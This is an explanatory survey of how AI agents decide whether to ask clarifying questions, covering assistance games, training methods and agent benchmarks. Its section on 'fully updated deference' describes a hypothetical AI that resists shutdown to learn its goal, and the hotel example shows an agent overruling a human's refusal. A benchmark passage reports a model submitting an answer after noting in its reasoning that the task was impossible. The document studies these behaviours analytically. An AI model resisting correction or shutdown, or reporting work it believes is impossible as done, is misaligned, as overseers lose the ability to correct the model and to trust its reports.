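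In Boutilier's model, the user only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human and the machine as two players in a game, both of whom can act. They receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops a method for solving larger such games, credits the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), and Shah and colleagues (2020).

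In such a game, the machine has an incentive to ask questions without being instructed to, because it does better when the human gets what they want and it isn't told what that is. The human has an incentive to teach, which can mean acting differently from how they would act alone.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and would make two of them if acting alone. A robot that assumes the human is choosing this way can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its best guess is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The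 human gets a better result by making one paperclip and one staple, as long as the robot understands that this means the human is nearly indifferent. A principal's answer can likewise be a hint about what to do rather than a literal report. For example, a traveller who says "I don't mind about the price" before a £15 choice may care a good deal about the price when the choice is a £150 one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best strategies for both players reduces to solving a POMDP, in which the machine's beliefs about θ summarise everything it needs from the past. This is still difficult to compute, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made it exponentially easier by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms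 for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave the first algorithms that provably learn to play a repeated version efficiently when the assistant sees only the human's actions.

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine will let people switch it off. Neth explains it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. By Rob's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and lets Alice decide, she will accept 60% of the time, when the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Alice's refusal is equivalent to switching Rob off, and Rob has no reason to prevent it, because she refuses only when the hotel would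 be bad for her.

### A need that is not on the list

An agent can put a value only on questions about possibilities it has considered. If a traveller can't use stairs, but the agent's list of possible intents covers only price and speed, the agent will assign no value to asking about stairs, because the answer wouldn't matter under any intent on the list. Under the rules of probability, a possibility that starts with zero probability also stays at zero, whatever evidence the agent later receives.

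An agent that has overlooked a possibility assigns no value to asking about it, however large the potential loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the traveller needs step-free access, that a wrong booking would be 40 points worse for them, and that the step-free route is too slow to book for everyone. Asking is then worth 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, which exceeds the 0.5-point penalty for asking. If the agent instead gives that need a probability of zero, it calculates the value of asking as zero, even if the loss would be 4,000 points.

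Software analysts have the same difficulty, like the one who discussed a smart lift at length without thinking of certification. Language models may reduce the problem because they are trained on text about many journeys and can suggest needs that no programmer would have listed. REVOIR's model can also replace its five possible intents after each reply, so it can add step-free access if a traveller happens to mention a wheelchair. But REVOIR estimates a question's value by simulating replies from users with the intents already on its list, so it tends to undervalue open questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?", which are mainly meant to bring up something new.

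### Answers that are wrong

To learn from an answer, an agent needs some idea of how a person with each intent would reply. The simplest assumption is that people always answer correctly. A common alternative is that they choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably they pick what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random. If a traveller who wants the cheapest train rates the two bookings at 10 and 4, a β of about 0.23 means they would choose correctly 80% of the time.

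If the agent gets β wrong, it may ask the wrong kind of question. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) describes a robot that misjudges what people want because it assumes their task demonstrations are rational. A robot that has learned how unreliable the demonstrations are can ask people to compare two options instead. Assistance games don't strictly depend on the assumption that the human is rational, since Malik and colleagues' method also works without it.

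Even a small chance of error can stop a confident agent from deferring. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking and following her answer is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. He would still book if he asked and treated her reply merely as evidence. A "no" would probably be genuine, but Alice loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes and gains 45 from one she likes, so Rob would overrule her.

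Rob's reasoning is sound if its estimates of Alice's gains and losses are right. But an agent that underestimates how much she would mind will overrule her just as confidently. Neth points out that people sometimes lie about their preferences, including to themselves, so making Rob certain that every answer is true would give it a false belief.

Models based on β also treat mistakes as random, but the errors interviewers encounter are often systematic. Nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. A warehouse manager who has picked up a false detail from an analyst may repeat it each time the subject comes up, and an agent that expects random errors would take each repetition as further confirmation.

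### An agent that stops deferring

In the hotel example, Rob has a reason to defer only while uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, argues that this makes uncertainty a poor basis for keeping control of a very capable AI.

In one example, an AI thinks one of three goals is right and starts pursuing the first. It then sees its programmers reaching for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong. If it continues, it will have to compromise between the other two. If the compromise would score 5 out of 10 on whichever goal is right, and people acting without the AI would score 7, the AI should let them switch it off rather than compromise. But it could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal and score 10. By its own calculation, this is the best option. An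 AI that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

The outcome may not be so bad if one of the three goals is what people want, but if none of them is, the AI will become certain of a false account of what people want and have no further reason to listen to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It needs people only until they tell it the colour.

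Defenders of assistance games reply that this objection applies to agents whose list of possible goals omits the right one. An agent that gives every plausible goal some probability and weighs the evidence properly should get closer to the truth as it learns, so it should know what people want by the time it stops deferring. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten reports, Russell adds that designing a machine to learn human goals is real progress over writing them down by hand, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of an enormous number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the objection is decisive, accepts that a rule for learning goals may be much simpler than the goals themselves. But he argues that an AI with the wrong rule will learn the wrong goal and resist correction, and that nobody needs the off switch if the rule is perfect.

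The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can design a good enough learning rule. Even if the defenders are right about what such a rule would achieve, uncertainty offers little protection against a mistake in the rule itself, as Yudkowsky points out. The stakes are much lower for a booking agent, but an agent that is sure the traveller cares only about price also has no reason to ask about stairs.

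Language models are often certain when they shouldn't be. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models, given vague requests from simulated users, could pick out the intended task from 15 candidates after a conversation. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged between 22% and 32% across three kinds of work, compared with 48% for people in the same setting. For some models, the researchers also separated wrong choices into "confidently wrong" and "honestly uncertain". The largest Qwen3.5 model was both confidently right and confidently wrong more often than the smallest. A value-of-information rule can lead an honestly uncertain model to ask another question, but a confidently wrong model following the same rule will proceed without asking.

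One safeguard is to require the agent to get permission for certain actions, however sure it is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) tracks what the user has authorized separately from what the agent believes, so an answer can matter because it gives permission, even if it tells the agent nothing else. Under such a rule, a booking agent would have to show the traveller the train before paying for it. The traveller could then object to changing trains at a station without lifts, if they knew it had none.

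## How language models are prompted and trained to ask

An agent can only weigh the questions it generates, and most language models rarely generate any. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a set of ambiguous questions, and it asked for clarification about 15% of the time and otherwise answered. Developers can get a model to ask more through instructions, which are quick to write and leave the model itself unchanged, or through training, which can reward questions for what they achieve.

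### Asking by instruction

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a short description of a subject and its conversation with the user so far, and told it to write whichever question would reveal the most. With different prompts, it wrote three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example |
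|---|---|
| A made-up case for the user to judge | Would you read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? |
| Open-ended | What hobbies do you enjoy in your free time, and why? |

Li and colleagues had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself, or to follow the user's latest remark and lose track of the task. Restricting the model to one kind of question reduced the problem.

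In the test of GATE, 388 people each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some answered the model's questions for five minutes. Others spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelling real articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged 16 new articles, 28 new situations or 54 new addresses, depending on their subject.

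GPT-4 then read what a person had written and estimated the probability that this person would say yes to each new case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. After every minute, Li and colleagues measured how much this score exceeded GPT-4's score with no information about the person. A method that produced good predictions after two minutes therefore beat one that needed all five.

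By this measure, open-ended questions did significantly better than written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the loaf of bread. The email result is weaker than it sounds, because people's written descriptions of a valid address made the predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Only the made-up cases did significantly better than no information for email addresses. GATE's advantage was also not always significant when Li and colleagues looked only at the final scores. The questions seem to have drawn out useful information sooner, but not necessarily much more of it.

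On a scale from 1 to 7, participants generally rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and they rated yes-or-no questions and made-up cases as easier. The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. Those who wrote about articles gave their coverage an average rating of 5.3, then lowered it to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the loaf of bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Like Digital's experts, they needed to see particular examples to realize what they had left out.

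The preprint of the same title by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describes the same experiment with a different emphasis. It highlights yes-or-no questions, which did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, though not significantly for the loaf of bread. It also presents the email task as gathering software requirements, whereas the 2025 version presents it as finding out what people believe about email addresses. The later description fits better because the participants had no software to build and were just asked what looked right to them.

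The 2025 version adds checks with other models. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles, but it could get stuck on a subject. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might help people prepare for emergencies.

GPT-4o sometimes misread participants' answers when predicting their decisions. One participant said "no" when the model asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this, but GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address. Li and colleagues treat the "no" as a careless answer. The participant could also have meant that the full stop was optional, in which case the two answers were consistent and GPT-4o misread the first.

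### Comparing possible solutions first

GATE relies on the model to judge which question would reveal the most. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspect that models are worse at this than at solving problems, perhaps because the text they learn from contains few clarifying questions. Their method has the model write solutions first:

1. The model writes several solutions that all fit the request.
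2. It writes several questions that might tell these solutions apart.
3. For each question, it groups the solutions by the answer they imply.
4. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, adds the answer to the request and starts again.

Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of names, and the model writes eight versions. Four keep the first copy of each name and four keep the last. Only one treats "Smith" and "smith" as the same name. If all eight are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When a question divides N solutions into groups of size n₁, n₂ and so on, the uncertainty that should remain after the answer is:

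Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

Asking which copy to keep always leaves four programs, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking about capital letters leaves 7/8 × log₂ 7, or about 2.46 bits on average, because the answer will probably rule out only one program. The model should therefore ask which copy to keep. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject showing the user all eight programs, which could in principle settle everything, because the user would have to read them all.

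In tests on twenty questions and on writing code, the method chose more effective questions than a model that reasoned only about which question to ask. But the method uses a form of information gain, which ignores how much each difference matters. If treating "Smith" and "smith" as different people would send customers two bills, the agent should probably ask about capital letters first. The method also can't discover a need that none of its solutions meets, such as keeping the names in their original order.

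### Rewarding questions that lead to a good answer

Developers commonly train models on people's comparisons of possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions because people compare the replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A complete answer then looks more helpful than a question, even when the answer depends on a guess. The training methods described next are all meant to judge a question by its results.

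*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind that uses three language models. The Questioner, a small model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), receives a task such as recommending a good book. The Roleplayer answers the Questioner's questions as one of 110 invented people. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the description of that person and writes a personalised answer for the Questioner to aim at.

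A language model can calculate how probable it finds any piece of text. Andukuri and colleagues score a conversation by how probable the Oracle's answer becomes once the untrained Questioner has read it:

score = log p(Oracle's answer | task, conversation)

If a question reveals that the user loves crime novels, an answer recommending crime novels becomes more probable, and the conversation scores well. For each pair of task and character, the researchers ran ten conversations of up to three questions each. They kept the highest-scoring conversation, trained the original Questioner to ask the questions in it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

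A Questioner trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. The fix was to also train it on the answers it wrote after the best conversations. Training it on the Oracle's answers worked badly because they contained facts about the user that had never come up in conversation, so the Questioner learned to make up such facts.

After two rounds of training, the Questioner's answers were rated above the untrained model's by GPT-4 on 72% of tasks. This fell to 65% and 62% when two other models served as the Roleplayer, so the Questioner had partly adapted to the model it trained with. Better questions explain only some of the improvement, and much of what the Questioner learned was evidently how to use the replies. When the untrained model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 rated them above the untrained model's usual answers at most 57% of the time,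 and this advantage disappeared after a third round of training.

The Oracle's answers are also a doubtful target. One character, Zara, is an astrophysicist who sails and exchanges letters with a stranger. When the Oracle advised her on a job interview, it compared unexpected interview questions to these letters and recommended a routine as calming as sailing. A Questioner aiming for such an answer benefits from asking about Zara's hobbies, which a real applicant might reasonably consider a waste of time.

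### Rewards from later in the conversation

Zhang and colleagues worked with factual questions that people interpret differently, such as a question about "football". Their training data list the answers that different people expected, and they created a simulated user for each answer. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies with the meaning they intended, and the model answers each of them. The score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they expected.

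Suppose three users mean different things by the same request. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 1/3, while a question that separates the meanings could score 1. If all three users mean the same thing, a direct answer and a question could both score 1. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer, so the model gains nothing by asking when it doesn't need to.

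They trained on these comparisons with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more probable and the worse one less so. With *w* for the better reply and *l* for the worse one, training tries to reduce:

−log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The expression gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give *w* and less likely to give *l*.

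The results allow a direct comparison of different ways to score a question. They use F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and takes account of both how many of the expected answers the model gave and how many of its answers were right:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after seeing example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with questions scored by a model of people's ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
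| Asks, with questions scored by the probability of the expected answers, much as in STaR-GATE | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Asks, with questions scored by whether users got the expected answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies added little or nothing for two of the three models, which supports the suspicion that such ratings are a poor guide to useful questions. Checking whether users got the right answer worked best for all three.

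Asking also helped a good deal on questions with only one expected answer, where there was supposedly nothing to clarify. Llama 2's score on these rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarification can help a model find a correct answer in general. But each simulated user knows the answer to their own question, and a real person usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still have hinted at it, so the table may exaggerate how much asking would help real people.

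Most requests for help take longer than one question and one reply. In Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, the model tries out a possible reply, and GPT-4o-mini plays the user for the next few turns. The reward is the average over several such continuations of:

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success is, for example, whether the final code passes its tests. The second term penalises text the user has to read or write, by at most 1, and λ sets how severely. Another language model awards up to 1 point for how interactive the conversation was.

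One example shows why it matters to score a reply by what happens later in the conversation. A simulated user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asked about the user's preferences. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the next reply preferred the untrained model's program, which seemed more complete. A score for correct code gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the reward took later turns into account, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

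Wu and colleagues compared the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, with the same model before training, both with and without an instruction to ask questions:

| Task | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the intended text, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share of answers that are correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
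| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by a relative average of 18.5% compared with giving the model instructions. The absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity, as scored by another language model, rose much more, but the training rewarded it directly, so a high score doesn't show that users were better off.

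Their experiment with people is better evidence of that. They asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the untrained one and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than users of the model with instructions. One user of the model with instructions complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained model liked being made to think of new things, though another had to repeat information. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the experiment doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate if they were free to stop sooner.

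### Learning from bad conversations

STaR-GATE learns from the best of ten conversations and ignores the other nine, so it has no examples of questions to avoid. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, use the worst conversation as well. They first train the model to imitate the best conversations, as in STaR-GATE. They then run new conversations and use DPO to make the best questions more probable and the worst ones less probable. They also apply DPO to the final answers, and a weight λ balances the two parts:

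total loss = (loss on questions + λ × loss on answers) / (1 + λ)

GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 83.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for STaR-GATE. DPO without the initial imitation reached only 61.3%, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. Leaving out the contrast between good and bad questions lowered the rate by 5.65 percentage points, and leaving out the separate treatment of answers lowered it by 2.12. The questions therefore seem to account for more of the gain than the answers do, unlike in STaR-GATE.

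However, GPT-4 was an unreliable judge. It tended to prefer whichever answer came first. The model trained with DPO alone, for example, won 73.7% of comparisons when its answer came first but only 49.0% when it came second. To correct for this, Dou and Liu ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. But GPT-4 also wrote the answers that the models were trained to aim at, so it may still favour answers like its own. The test used 10 invented characters rather than real people.

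Relying on simulated users alone is risky. Li and colleagues repeated their GATE experiment with language models in place of the participants. Methods that worked better with simulated users also tended to work better with people in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the task about moral judgements of stealing bread.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

In October 2026, M R and colleagues published a study that combines a more direct reward with a test on people. The task was to find out what picture someone wanted. An Oracle's answer mixes what the user needs with how GPT-4 happens to write, whereas M R and colleagues know exactly what each request leaves out, because they removed it themselves:

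1. They take a long description of a photograph, written by a person.
2. A language model splits it into separate details, each with a check such as "Is the car red?"
3. They hide between 1 and 15 details, with important ones more likely to be chosen, and a language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
4. The assistant reads the request and questions a simulated user, who has the full description but should reveal only what the assistant asks about.
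5. The assistant writes its own description of the picture, and a judge model checks it for the hidden details.

The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant's description contains. If the request leaves out ten details and the description includes four of them, the reward is 0.4. M R and colleagues also calculated a version that gives important details more weight, and it ranked the assistants in the same order.

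The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 290 descriptions. At each step the model attempted eight requests 32 times each, and they compared every attempt with the average for the same request. If the 32 attempts recovered 40% of the details on average, one that recovered 60% counted as +0.2, and training made the model more likely to write what it had written in that attempt. A detail that the model could easily guess would appear in nearly all 32 attempts, so it would hardly affect the comparison. This directs the training towards better questions rather than better guesses.

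The results on 78 new descriptions fit that aim. The assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, and the simulated user answered them all:

| Share of hidden details recovered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Before training, the model asked poor questions. It recovered 14.8% of the details by guessing, and asking a full set of questions added only 13 percentage points. After training, questions added almost 65 points, while guessing was no better.

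At equal numbers of questions, versions of the trained model also used about 22 to 37 more words per question, and the simulated user gave longer replies. Part of the improvement may come from asking for more at once. In a separate test, where the assistant decided when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points. Adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions reduced this advantage to 6 to 17 points. The adjusted figures probably understate the advantage, since a description that includes more of the hidden details will be longer.

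M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. When the two versions could decide for themselves when to stop asking, they generally stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask a set number of questions.

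For the test on people, the researchers used the version trained with patient users. Each of 76 participants completed six rounds, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one. In each round they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a description, and an image generator produced a picture from it. The researchers measured similarity by converting texts and pictures into lists of numbers and comparing those, with 1 as a perfect match:

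| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Participants got closer to the photograph with fewer answers and in less time. The gains were about twice as large with the trained model but small in absolute terms, perhaps because people's requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. However, with both models the final descriptions matched the photographs less well than the original requests had, though the decline was smaller with the trained model. The trained model's advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions, and the models did not differ significantly when people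 answered none or one, which again suggests that the questions caused the advantage.

The burden on participants is harder to judge. With the trained model they answered fewer questions, but the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough. Long questions may also have put them off, and word counts and timings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

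The untrained model had the same instructions to ask questions, so the comparison shows what training adds to prompting, but only for one small model and one task. A leading model might ask good questions about a picture from instructions alone, in which case training would add less. The study also didn't compare this method with CollabLLM or any other way of training a model to ask questions.

The participants' situation was also unusually favourable to questioning. They could answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, which they had throughout, and the picture they wanted never changed. In effect, every missing detail was a requirement they already had but hadn't stated. Someone with only a rough idea of the family breakfast picture they want for a furniture catalogue can't look up which wood the table should be made of.

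## Whether AI agents ask when they should

The assistants in M R and colleagues' picture experiment only had to ask questions and write a description. An agent working on a program or a database can also make an assumption at any step and carry on. It under-asks if it guesses at something only the principal could have told it, and over-asks if it interrupts the principal for an answer it didn't need or could have found itself. In most tests of these mistakes, researchers remove information from software tasks.

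### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had specialists put three to five gaps in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The rest are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California. They rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, and kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without the missing answers but usually could with them.

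The agent has a tool for asking a human questions, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. If the agent asks about one of the gaps, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

*Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and *precision* is the share of its questions that target a gap. The benchmark combines them in a score called Ask-F1:

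Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four address a different gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so it scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of the two would be 44%. The formula stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

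| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
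| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best results with the tool, 38% on database tasks and 12% on programming.

Success fell so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task had four gaps and the agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to its actual 39%. By the same calculation, resolving 80% of the gaps would bring success to about 79%, so a moderate improvement in asking could raise success substantially.

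In a fuller set of results that includes later models, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks and found 55% of their gaps, well ahead of the four models above. It solved 27% of the database tasks, compared with 39% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both developers have since released newer models.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task and tended to proceed on a wrong assumption. For example, when a request concerned mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway.

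An agent can't avoid these failures by asking all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the tool for asking, but no access to the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which were often visible in the request itself. To notice most of the other gaps, the agent had to look at the data. For instance, only an agent that has seen seven similar columns of ratings will know to ask which one counts as the "overall" rating.

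Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask questions. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. Even without the bonus, a question was worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of targeting a gap. Training improved precision, recall and the number of tasks solved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and training and testing relied on the same strict judge of which questions were relevant.

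This judge rejects many questions that a helpful colleague would respond to. It counts very broad questions as irrelevant, and it answers only one part of a question that covers two gaps. The precision figures therefore probably overstate how much an agent would annoy a real person. Every task also contains gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent asks when nothing is missing.

### Asking about complete requests

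Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested agents on both complete and incomplete requests. They took 500 reports of real software problems and had GPT-4o write a shortened version of each with much of the detail removed. The agent received one version or the other at random, with one of three instructions about asking. In the table, the first figure in each pair is how often the agent failed to ask about a shortened report, and the second is how often it asked about a complete one:

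| Model | Told it could ask | Told to check that everything was clear | Told that asking was critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |

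The instruction changed how often most of these models asked questions, but it didn't make them much better at telling the two kinds of report apart. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking almost always, while DeepSeek asked less the more strongly the researchers encouraged it to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the strongest instruction.

The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that read the code first and asked questions after that would have counted as not asking, even though the database experiment suggests that reading first is often sensible.

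In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask about the shortened reports. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while DeepSeek reached 59% and Llama 54%. The better models could evidently use answers well, though they often didn't ask when not required to. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, including some that the code could have answered. Qwen also sometimes searched for a file after the simulated user had told it which one to change.

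These models are now old, but newer ones also ask too rarely. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. It ran each model in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Across 48 tasks with unclear or missing information, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The harness affected the rate of asking more than the model did, so a developer may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

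Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task:

| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
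| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that one question would recover all the missing information. Even so, asking hardly helped with missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about them. An agent without a clear goal often gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but if it doesn't know a file is off limits, it can open the file and finish the job with no sign that anything has gone wrong. The agent in the earlier train example has the same problem if it has never considered that the traveller might be unable to use stairs. A principal is probably better off stating such limits at the start than relying on the agent to ask.

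### The value of an early answer

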